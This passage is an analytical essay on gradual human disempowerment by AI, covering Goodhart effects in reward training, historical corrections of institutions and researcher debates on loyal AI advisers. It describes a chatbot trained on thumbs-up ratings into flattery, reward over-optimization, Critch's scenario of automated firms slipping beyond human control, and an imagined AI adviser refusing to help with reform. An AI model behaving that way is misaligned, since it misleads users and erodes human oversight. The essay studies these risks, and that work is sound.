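Among a million plans, the largest error is typically in the high hundreds or more. That is so large that it hardly matters whether a plan's true value is 3 or −3, so the ministry in effect picks at random. It would have done much better by looking at only ten plans.

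Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved general versions of this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered options that score above a threshold, where the error in the score is independent of the option's true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of those options falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed enough and value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes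 a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the generous assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They found that when both are light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. For a heavy-tailed discrepancy, they constructed an example in which over-optimization does occur. In the hospital calculation, the winner is never worse, on average, than a plan picked at random. It could be worse only if raising the score lowered the value, as when a hospital shortens its waiting list by refusing to put patients on it. Kwa and colleagues mention such trade-offs as a separate reason why extreme optimization might do harm.

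Strength alone, then, does not turn a flawed goal into a disaster. The kind of flaw matters at least as much.

Chatbot training gives some evidence about real flaws. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. They also cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao and co-authors, who found that a chatbot's true performance starts to fall if it is trained too hard on an imperfect reward.

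Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had started flattering people and agreeing with almost anything, although users liked its answers individually. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

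### Profit, GDP and body counts

A social theorist might read this with some impatience. Max Weber distinguished an economy's formal rationality, or how far people can calculate in it, above all in money, from its substantive rationality, or how well it provides for people by some standard of value. He thought the two could diverge, and that capitalism was much better at the first. Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. School test scores were one of his examples. Simon Kuznets, who developed national income accounts for the United States, warned Congress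 in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from its income.

Their successors cite many cases. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets and bureaucracies "slow-AIs" and lists the Vietnam War's body counts among their failures. American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave their units a reason to inflate the count. LWN, a news site for software developers, reported on a talk about Google. In 2019 Google handled 90% of web searches, so it had few new users left to gain. The speaker interpreted internal memos from the company's monopoly trials as showing that it "made search worse" to keep growing.

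The theory is old, and the redundancy charge is mostly right about it. Even the selection effect in the hospital example has a precedent outside AI. Petroleum engineers noticed in 1971 that whoever wins an auction for an oil lease has probably overestimated the oil. The distinction based on tails is more recent, and it adds a condition, missing from Campbell's rule, under which optimizing a bad measure is still worthwhile.

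The cases are weaker evidence that institutions already *over*-optimize. People in countries with a high GDP per head generally live longer than people in poor ones, so pursuing GDP, though it leaves much out, has probably been closer to the benign case than to the harmful one. Profit is mixed, as Stross's example of cars suggests, because cars kill a great many people but also get people to work. The clearest example is engagement, the time and attention that people give to a website. Stross explained that people attend to threats and horrors as readily as to pleasures, so a system that selects for attention will show them both. Newspaper editors knew this too, but they could not test thousands of items against each reader's reactions, as machine learning systems do. In the critics' best case of an institution over-optimizing, AI was therefore already doing the optimizing, which gives the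 safety researchers some support.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Until recently, the claim that AI would have ideas beyond the reach of any organisation was mostly a forecast, with board games as the main exception, but by late 2026 it had better support. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann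 Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

The Riemann proof was the largest of a series of results. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions 377 further results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Capable people at universities had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, so the proof is evidence against the idea that AI only does what a large, well-run institution could do anyway.

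It also gets around Miles's recognition problem. An expert told Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the only reason to take it seriously was the Lean check. Mathematicians had been able to rely on one another with the finite simple groups, but they accepted this argument before they could follow it because Lean had checked each step.

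Humans have some understanding of the announced proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and summarizes it in three sentences. But the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, notes that they have so far yielded no general lessons about how to do mathematics. He also stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude's work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. If Marcus is right, the system that went beyond human limits consisted of a person and an AI working together inside a company.

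That hardly weakens the point for structural risk. When Miles compared corporations with AI, he assumed for simplicity that the corporations didn't use AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the case he set aside, in which AI gives a firm with an ordinary commercial goal help that its staff could never have given.

A bigger limitation is that mathematics has an unusually good score. The Lean check has practically no error, so in the terms of the hospital example *X* is zero and a longer search can only help. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. A company can test whether a product sells, but nobody can definitely test whether it is good for the people who buy it, or whether a new welfare policy is fair.

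If AI improves fastest where a test exists, institutions will get much better at raising sales, clicks and test scores well before they get better at what those numbers are meant to measure. That would be a reason to expect the gap in Kulveit and colleagues' fourth step to widen. The harm would depend on how the errors in those numbers change at extremes that no company or government has yet reached. The good record of profit and GDP under human management is weak evidence about those extremes.

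## The reply that no outside institution could correct the system

When an institution pursues the wrong goal, someone else has often been able to stop it. In the 1830s British cotton mills worked children for twelve hours a day or more, and a mill owner who shortened their hours would have lost business to the others. The children had no vote and were in no position to strike, but Parliament could restrain all the owners at once. It limited children's hours in 1833 and appointed inspectors. In 1847 it passed a ten-hour day for women and teenagers, with the votes of many landowners whose rents did not depend on cotton.

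An outside check is one applied by people whose power comes from something the failing institution doesn't control. For example, states have restrained markets, and rival states have conquered or outgrown badly run ones. Regimes that ruined their own people have run short of taxes and soldiers and collapsed. Safety researchers reply to the rediscovery charge that AI would weaken all of these checks together, because it would do the work of the economy, culture and the state at the same time. They argue that anyone who tried to correct a failing institution would be going through the same change, and would have less power to correct anything and less reason to try. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

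The old checks were never very dependable. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, and the same family still rules the country. So a regime can ruin its people for decades without collapsing, even when it needs them as farmers and soldiers.

### How trouble in one system reaches the others

The argument for mutual reinforcement starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state influence one another through channels that work regardless of human values. Money can pay for lobbying whether it belongs to a tobacco company or a children's charity. Until now, most of the money, votes and ideas in these channels have come from people, who at least have human needs. Kulveit and colleagues imagine citizens using the state and public opinion to protect their place in the economy. Companies that profit from replacing people then have a reason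 to lobby the same politicians and try to persuade the same public, and each success brings them more money for further efforts.

Repairing one system also tends to shift the burden to another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to depend on thousands of employers now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that such payments could also turn people against one another. If the total is fixed, he said, the recipients are like baby birds cheeping for the same food, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. He admitted that people might instead press together for a larger total.

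Pensioners are a counterexample. In most rich democracies they do little paid work and live largely on state payments, yet politicians are afraid of them. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the American state pension, into private accounts. He had just won re-election and his party controlled Congress, but the plan never came to a vote. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be pensioners one day. The vote can therefore protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live in states that still need nearly everyone else, so their example doesn't show whether votes would still protect people in a state that needed nobody.

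All three systems also face the same incentives. If companies alone were replacing people, voters could turn to the state for help. But a ministry can also save money by using AI, as can a newspaper or a film studio. A government that insisted on human officials might fall behind one that didn't. Democracies have long survived lobbying and dependence on benefits, so most of the argument depends on the shared incentive, which would stop one system from rescuing another.

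The strength of that incentive is open to dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there are only a few leading AI companies and states, which deal with one another repeatedly and so have a chance to cooperate. Governments can also regulate companies. Even culture may correct itself to some extent, because people whom AI manipulates will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will prefer to copy those who are flourishing.

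### Weber, Ellul, Marcuse and Winner on closed systems

The idea that no institution stands outside the system is much older than AI. Weber (1909), in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, a speech to the German Association for Social Policy, called the advance of bureaucracy irresistible and said it was leading to a society like ancient Egypt's, but with better technical foundations. He told his audience that they could not change its course and should ask instead what they could set against the bureaucratic machine to keep a part of humanity free of it.

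Many of Weber's listeners wanted the state to take over private industry and expected it to treat workers better. In the most relevant passage, he replied that officials who ran a coal mine would have the same daily quarrels with the miners as any private owner, and would come to think like one. He said conditions in the state's own mines were already the worst anywhere, and that only a community independent of the employer's outlook could keep up a decent social policy in the long run. In a 1918 pamphlet he argued more generally that private and public bureaucracies check each other to some degree, and that the two would merge into a single hierarchy if socialists abolished private capitalism.

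This is well beyond an adumbration by Merton's standard, because Weber gives both the mechanism, in which two institutions that used to restrain each other come to share one outlook, and the consequence. AI might produce something similar without nationalisation if companies and ministries came to rely on the same few models for the same reasons. Weber's version does not include the loss of dependence on workers, since his merged hierarchy would still have needed miners, who could have gone on strike.

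Weber also thought that institutions were deeply alike. In the chapter on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he finds the same ranks, files and trained staff in ministries, churches, parties and firms, and says it makes no difference whether people call the authority public or private. The anthology also includes Louis Althusser, a French Marxist who connected schools, the media, churches and even families to the state. On that view, culture is not really outside the system either, although Althusser expected people to keep fighting over it.

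Jacques Ellul extended the idea from offices to methods. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), he used "technique" to mean the most efficient rational methods available in every field of activity. He argued that once one method is measurably better, nobody really chooses it, because anyone who keeps to the old one falls behind. The state is under the same pressure, since its planners and police also rely on technique, and its politicians end up approving whatever answer the experts have found to be efficient. Ellul described this shared incentive some seventy years before "Gradual Disempowerment" did. He even thought that most rebellion was a harmless release that helped people put up with the system.

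The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse was more interested in why people did not object. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he described a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He wrote that advanced industrial society seemed able to contain social change by reconciling the forces that opposed the system or defeating their protests. According to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021), he was trying to explain why capitalism had been unexpectedly resilient, and he attributed this to consumer goods, rising living standards and mass entertainment.

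Marcuse's account anticipates relative disempowerment, in which people live well and don't much mind their loss of influence, but it fits the harsher version poorly. The society he describes gives workers goods to keep them quiet because it needs their labor and spending. A society that could manage without either might not provide those goods.

Langdon Winner drew this tradition together in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which gives the most useful account of how a system gains influence over the outside institutions that could correct it. He called the process "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A large technical system comes to control its markets and influence the agencies meant to regulate it. Its managers look for new missions that suit their equipment, encourage the needs they serve, and find or create crises that justify expansion.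 Winner thus explains how the economy influences both the state and culture. Critics who say that mutual reinforcement is an old idea could base much of their case on his work alone.

### Corrections that came anyway

Since then, the system has been more open to correction than these books suggest. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971. Austria finished building a nuclear power station but never switched it on, because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Bureaucracies sometimes close too, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did at the start of 1985 after controlling American air fares for more than four decades. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in the same year that *One-Dimensional Man* came out. Marcuse's account of how the system absorbs opposition soon became a central text for the New Left, which opposed nearly everything he had criticised.

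The correction to bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama, came from outside the city. Black residents made up most of the passengers, and from December 1955 they boycotted the buses for more than a year. The bus company depended on their fares and lost a great deal of money, which kept the issue alive, but the city held out. Segregation ended because federal courts ruled it unconstitutional, and Montgomery's officials could not dismiss a federal judge.

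For over a century, intelligent people have claimed that no outside institution could correct the system, and somebody has kept finding one. A sceptic can infer that the latest such claim deserves less belief. This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is very confident that correction will fail, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed, partly because the older writers did not all make the prediction that failed. Ellul wrote in the foreword to the American edition that his forecast would be wrong if enough people became aware of the threat and decided to assert their freedom. Weber's forecast that bureaucracy would keep growing has held up rather well. Parliament restrained the mills by creating a corps of inspectors, and most later corrections also added officials, so bureaucracy grew even as people used it to correct other problems.

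Marcuse made an exception for outsiders, which complicates the argument for both sides. At the end of his book he placed what hope he had in them, including "the unemployed and the unemployable", because the system gave them nothing that would keep them loyal. Gradual disempowerment would produce many such people. If Marcuse was right, people who lost their usefulness might become more dangerous to the system, at least for a while. But he gave no reason to think the outsiders would win, and said that nothing indicated a good end.

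The corrections favour the safety researchers in one respect. They were all made by people, whether federal judges, Austrian voters or landowners in Parliament, within institutions that depended on people to run them. Nobody has yet seen whether correction would succeed or fail in a society whose institutions don't depend on people.

### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi thought that one should normally expect correction. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he described a double movement in nineteenth-century society. Governments and traders extended markets to things that nobody had produced for sale, above all labour, land and money. At the same time people protected themselves with factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. Polanyi thought that laissez-faire had been planned but that this protective response had not. He didn't think socialists had organised it, because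 similar laws appeared under very different governments, often with the support of people who believed in free trade.

His theory explains why harm tends to provoke opposition. An unregulated market hurts farmers, factory workers and bankers in different ways, so somebody with influence usually has a reason to resist it. The same might well be true of AI. When office workers lose their jobs, shops lose customers, landlords lose tenants and governments lose income tax. All of them would have reason to complain long before people in general lost control.

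Polanyi's injured groups, however, mostly kept the source of their power. A landowner hurt by cheap foreign grain still owned the land, and a weaver's son could find work in a mill and later join a union. In gradual disempowerment, the injury is the loss of power. A shopkeeper without customers has a grievance but less money to give to a political campaign, and the same is true of the landlord and the office worker. Polanyi's mechanism would still work in the early years, while most people had something left to bargain with, so it would matter a good deal whether they acted then.

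In Polanyi's account of the "double movement," societies do react to markets, but the reaction may be worse than what provoked it. He thought that the strain between markets and social protection had helped bring on fascism, which he saw as a way of rescuing the market economy by destroying democracy.

Polanyi also had an example of redistribution going wrong. In 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, agreed to top up poor labourers' wages according to the price of bread, and other parishes did the same. Polanyi believed that employers responded by paying less, and that the labourers became dependent and lost their self-respect. Later historians have argued that he relied on the biased report of a royal commission that wanted the payments stopped, so his account isn't strong evidence about universal incomes. But it does show that people worried about citizens living on public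 money long before AI researchers did.

### Jedlička's missing feedback

Feedback is positive when a change sets off effects that enlarge it, and negative when the effects reduce it, as a thermostat does. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only the positive kind. People in their scenarios stand by as "relatively static onlookers" while one system damages another. He thinks that real societies would interpret what was happening, argue about it and fight over it, and he proposes five groups of mechanisms that could change the outcome:

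- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** People with a grievance organise, and others organise against them. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI companies, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work.
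- **Path dependence.** Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain settled a quarrel between railway companies over the width of the track with a law in 1846, and engineers have lived with the result ever since.
- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread through them at different speeds and perhaps in different directions.
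- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others feel that AI is taking away their freedom to choose, and resist because of it.

He derives what he calls the "social singularity" from these. It is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, a threshold in what AI can do. If the expectation is strong enough to change how companies build AI or how governments control it, the social change comes first and may prevent the technical one. A prediction of this kind can therefore be self-defeating. "Gradual Disempowerment" might be a small example, since it was published in the hope that people would prevent what it describes.

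Jedlička attributes the omission to technological determinism, which has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, technology alone dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters most. Kulveit and colleagues hardly fit the strong form, because their scenario is driven by competition between people, firms and states, a social arrangement that people can sometimes agree to limit. The weak form fits better, since they assume that AI able to replace nearly everyone will arrive and ask what follows.

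Jedlička prefers a metaphor from Alex Roland, a historian of warfare, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. The metaphor suits one person deciding alone, but when ten firms face the same door, and those that go through will take the customers of those that stay behind, each firm is free to choose only in a limited sense.

His list also weakens the thesis less than he suggests. Path dependence could lock in the replacement of people as easily as it could prevent it. People who are attached to AI companions or work at AI companies would defend the new order. He grants that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them, and that people might still lose control permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that have escaped every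 trap so far may not escape the next. His argument counts mainly against a smooth decline and leaves open whether people would keep control after a rough one.

### Whether the brakes would still work

A toy calculation shows what is in dispute. Give the economy, culture and the state each a misalignment score *m*, where 0 means that a system serves people perfectly. Suppose that every year each system drifts by 1 point on its own and also picks up a tenth of the score of each of the other two. Meanwhile people push back and remove a fraction *k* of the score. If all three scores are equal, the yearly change in each is

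1 + 0.2*m* − *km*

and the score settles where this comes to zero, at 1/(*k* − 0.2). If people remove half of the misalignment each year, it settles at about 3.3. (It would have settled at 2 if the other two systems had stayed perfectly aligned.) If people remove only 30%, it settles at 10. At 20% or below it never settles.

The numbers are made up, but they help separate Jedlička's complaint that the gradual scenarios leave out *k* from the question of whether *k* would fall. The best reply available to Kulveit and colleagues is that it would, because strikes, boycotts, votes and riots all work better against institutions that need the people taking part. It wouldn't have to fall to zero. In the example, a drop from 50% to 30% triples the misalignment, and a further drop to 20% removes any limit on it.

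Duvenaud gave part of this answer before Jedlička wrote. He told Wiblin that he expects plenty of resistance, with voters afraid for their jobs and every politician promising to keep people in charge. But he thinks the winners will find no workable way to slow automation, because any party in power faces the same competition from abroad. Angry voters will then elect somebody who makes the same promise more loudly. He pointed out that no country ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

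This reply is probably too pessimistic about policy. Governments have kept people in jobs that machines could do, and paid for it. New Jersey, for example, still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A rich country can afford many such rules while they cost little, but the cost would grow as machines outperformed people by more.

A critic in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end the situation if people were starving while the economy put up gold statues to AI gods. A co-author made a relevant point in reply to a different commenter, who expected powerful people to keep their power by asking well-aligned AI systems for advice. The co-author thought this assumed more individual control than leaders have even today, because prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more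 than they direct them. In exchange for money and status, each of them "serves the local god", mostly without noticing.

This reply has some merit, since reforming ministers do sometimes become defenders of their ministries. But if institutions already governed their leaders so completely, it would be hard to explain the Clean Air Acts or the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The critic who imagined the statues made a similar objection, asking why the world is as prosperous as it is if coordination is so hard. A possible answer is that institutions needed prosperous people, but that depends on the evidence on taxes and oil, which was moderate at best.

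Another reader suggested physically leaving the system, writing that for much of the past 10,000 years people who disliked their society could leave and start another, and that AI might soon help small groups build colonies in space. Someone replied that a colony that depended on AI would have the same problem. The divergence between countries that Jedlička pointed to offers a refuge closer than space. Sweden and the United States have competed in the same markets for generations and still have different welfare states, so competition leaves some room for difference. It is much less clear whether it would leave enough room for a country that kept people employed at great expense.

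### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

By the spring of 2026 the public was much closer to Jedlička's quarrelsome society than to one that slides quietly into dependence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an NBC News poll in which American voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Residents were fighting plans for data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders had taken up the cause. In April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Activists condemned the attack, but many people on social media applauded it.

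Organised protest was small by comparison. A march against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. This is the loop from economic to political power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though oil and tobacco companies used it long before AI companies did.

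Political spending did not always prevent oversight of AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That September California passed a law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. This negative feedback met opposition in December, when President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

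We can learn little about gradual disempowerment from these measures, because they deal with catastrophic accidents and the safety of children. None of them limits how far a company may replace its staff. The clearest limit of that kind came from a strike in 2023, when Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months and the studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. This was a real correction, and the writers got it because the studios could not make television without them, as the dependence argument would lead us to expect.

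Transformer observes that the people with the most leverage over large companies are customers, workers, investors and voters. Workers have leverage only while a company needs them, and customers mostly get their money from working. Investors would keep their leverage under automation, but there are fewer of them and many stand to gain from it. Outside pressure would then depend mostly on the vote, along with a few legal powers. For example, residents who object to a data centre can sometimes stop it at a planning hearing, whether or not anyone wants their labour, because the builder needs land, electricity and a permit.

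A better test would be people who have already lost their usefulness, and at least one such case is mildly encouraging. In 1830 English farm labourers were losing their winter work to threshing machines, so they smashed the machines and burned hayricks in what became known as the Swing riots. The government hanged some of them and transported hundreds to Australia. Yet the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Great Reform Act followed a year later. The labourers frightened voters into changing the system, though they did not get the vote themselves for another half century.

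## Whether AI advisers loyal to individuals would solve the problem

Rulers in the older theories are badly informed. Max Weber thought that a minister was always a dilettante compared with trained civil servants, and that officials liked to keep what they knew to themselves. Four centuries earlier, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that a prince who relied on one very prudent adviser might govern well, but not for long, because the adviser would soon take the state from him. Machiavelli did not discuss an adviser who was that capable and also reliably loyal.

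Single-single alignment, in which one AI is aligned with one person, might give a president or a shareholder an adviser that knew more than any official and had no career to protect. Some AI safety researchers think this is the biggest weakness in the gradual disempowerment argument, because people about to lose control could ask their AI adviser what was coming and do something about it.

### Greenblatt's objection

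Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. If engineers solve single-single alignment with little loss of performance, Greenblatt expects the people who run companies and governments to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of organising them. They will reject any arrangement that the systems predict would make everybody lose control, including the person asking. Self-interest would be enough to motivate this, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and most of them would see the danger in telling an AI to pursue an organisation's mission instead of obeying them.

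Greenblatt accepts that organisations might delude a great many people, but he doesn't believe that very powerful people would let their own organisations delude them without ever asking for advice. He therefore worries more about some people using AI to take power from others, which he thinks needs different remedies.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that if alignment is solved, each of the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states could have a truthful superintelligent assistant. Its guess is that AI would be ten times less likely to disempower everyone under those conditions than to cause either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment. At worst, these few dozen people could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and control what the systems had won.

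Greenblatt admits that this would be little comfort to most people. He thinks the typical person could still lose their job and most of their political influence, and then live on whatever the powerful chose to provide. He disputes only the strongest form of the thesis, that nobody keeps control.

The objection rests partly on an idea from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this idea loosely to competition for influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that whatever an AI system with bad goals could do to gain influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI could do too. If such a system controls 1% of the world's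 resources and people control the rest, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. They can invest, build and lobby as it does, and decide later how to use what they gain.

Christiano discussed ways in which the assumption can fail. People care about things besides the distant future. If they put only a tenth of their resources into influencing it while the AI put in everything, the AI could turn its 1% into roughly 10%. Christiano treated this as a one-time loss for people, not one that would keep growing.

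If the assumption holds, Greenblatt's argument does not depend on companies or states cooperating. An owner could keep his share of the world by letting his AI compete as hard as anyone else's.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch and his critics had discussed much of this four years earlier. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story in which companies buy "management assistant" software. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, then form the closed loop that Critch calls a "production web" and that he and Russell described again in 2023.

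People benefit from this at first. The companies replace their workers but give them generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are harming consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs and cannot shut it down. It gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need to live.

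In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves, whereas in the first the companies abandon them for digital currencies. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who stops to look in a shop window will catch up. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping just one friend away from the restaurant. Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system may likewise achieve little, and may even be harder than changing the structure around it.

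Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that his stories showed ordinary misalignment, because the software was not doing what its owners wanted. Christiano asked why any company would try to maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. He argued that competition could force every company to produce and invest as efficiently as possible, but that this did not determine what anyone did with the proceeds. A loyal automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If oxygen ran short, loyal machines would work as hard to secure it as they did to build factories. Kosoy added that people could ask a loyal AI to work out how AI systems should cooperate, so solving alignment might largely solve the problem of cooperation too.

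Critch replied with a more detailed story. An automated chief executive meets regularly with its company's board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The system may well warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Boards at other companies do the same, and all of them wish the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement.

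This is the best example in the exchange of loyal advice failing. The system obeys at every step and tells the truth, and the board still gives up control. But the example doesn't fully answer Christiano, because a company that holds no board meetings can still pay its profits to its shareholders. Critch also claims that companies with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other goals, at least early on, when ignoring human values gives them a real advantage.

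Critch also objected to calling a system simply aligned or misaligned. An alignment score of 0.9999 looks as good as 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The comparison holds only if small errors compound, and they might not if nearly aligned systems tended to correct themselves. Critch considered that possibility but doubted it.

### Whose adviser it would be

Jan Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt was mainly about who would own the AI. He pointed out that companies and other organisations develop and deploy most AI systems, and that these organisations serve people much less faithfully than they seem to. He doubted that anybody was seriously trying to align AI to individuals. Developers' published rules give his view some support. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, generally gives more weight to the company's guidance than to a business customer's,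 and more to the business customer's than to an ordinary user's.

Kulveit was also the co-author who wrote that leaders serve a "local god", so he expected even a prime minister's AI adviser to answer partly to the institution. He imagined a wise AI telling somebody that gradual disempowerment was under way and that stopping it would take a massive reform of government. The AI would then say that it could not help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government overseers were watching it, and would offer advice on mental health instead.

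Greenblatt's remedy was to give people AI representatives to look after their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argued that this would not be enough, because states and corporations would have AI working for them too. One commenter added that rich people could afford faster and more numerous AI systems, while reckless people would supervise theirs less. Those who started out powerful and took the most risks would then pull ahead. Another commenter thought that Kulveit underestimated how much the representatives could do.

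These are good reasons to doubt that AI advisers would protect ordinary people. They are weaker against Greenblatt's main claim, which requires only that a few people at the top have advisers loyal to them. A head of state or the owner of an AI company could probably arrange that.

Kulveit had already complained, in an early 2025 essay called "Shell Games and Flinches", that people in such conversations kept moving the hard part of the problem. When asked how humans would keep their economic power, they relied on the state to redistribute wealth, and when asked why the state would go on doing so, they relied on some other system that humans were supposed to still control. He was also suspicious of leaving the whole problem to future AI. The complaint is fair when someone appeals vaguely to democracy or future AI, but it doesn't fit Greenblatt very well, since he named the people he expected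 to keep control and explained why they would want to.

David Duvenaud conceded more, agreeing that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough and that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. He thought people might be fine if they had to give up little to cooperate, but could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if they had to give up a lot.

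He imagined a government installing an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so it ends up with a confused mix of both goals. Factions then compete to rewrite its instructions, until it is working for the growth of one part of the power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that such infighting could cause an existential catastrophe if it left the AI with a target badly at odds with humanity's interests, which narrows the disagreement considerably. An AI can be loyal only to instructions that somebody has settled, and officials within a government seldom all agree on what they want.

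For loyal AI advisers to help, leaders must also want good advice. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who took neither side wholeheartedly, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", the idea that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't produce wisdom from nowhere. If someone most wants to avoid causing trouble, an obedient AI will respect that. An AI that pushed its user towards wiser choices might do better, but the user would then be less clearly in charge. Machiavelli similarly thought that a prince who was not wise himself could not be well advised.

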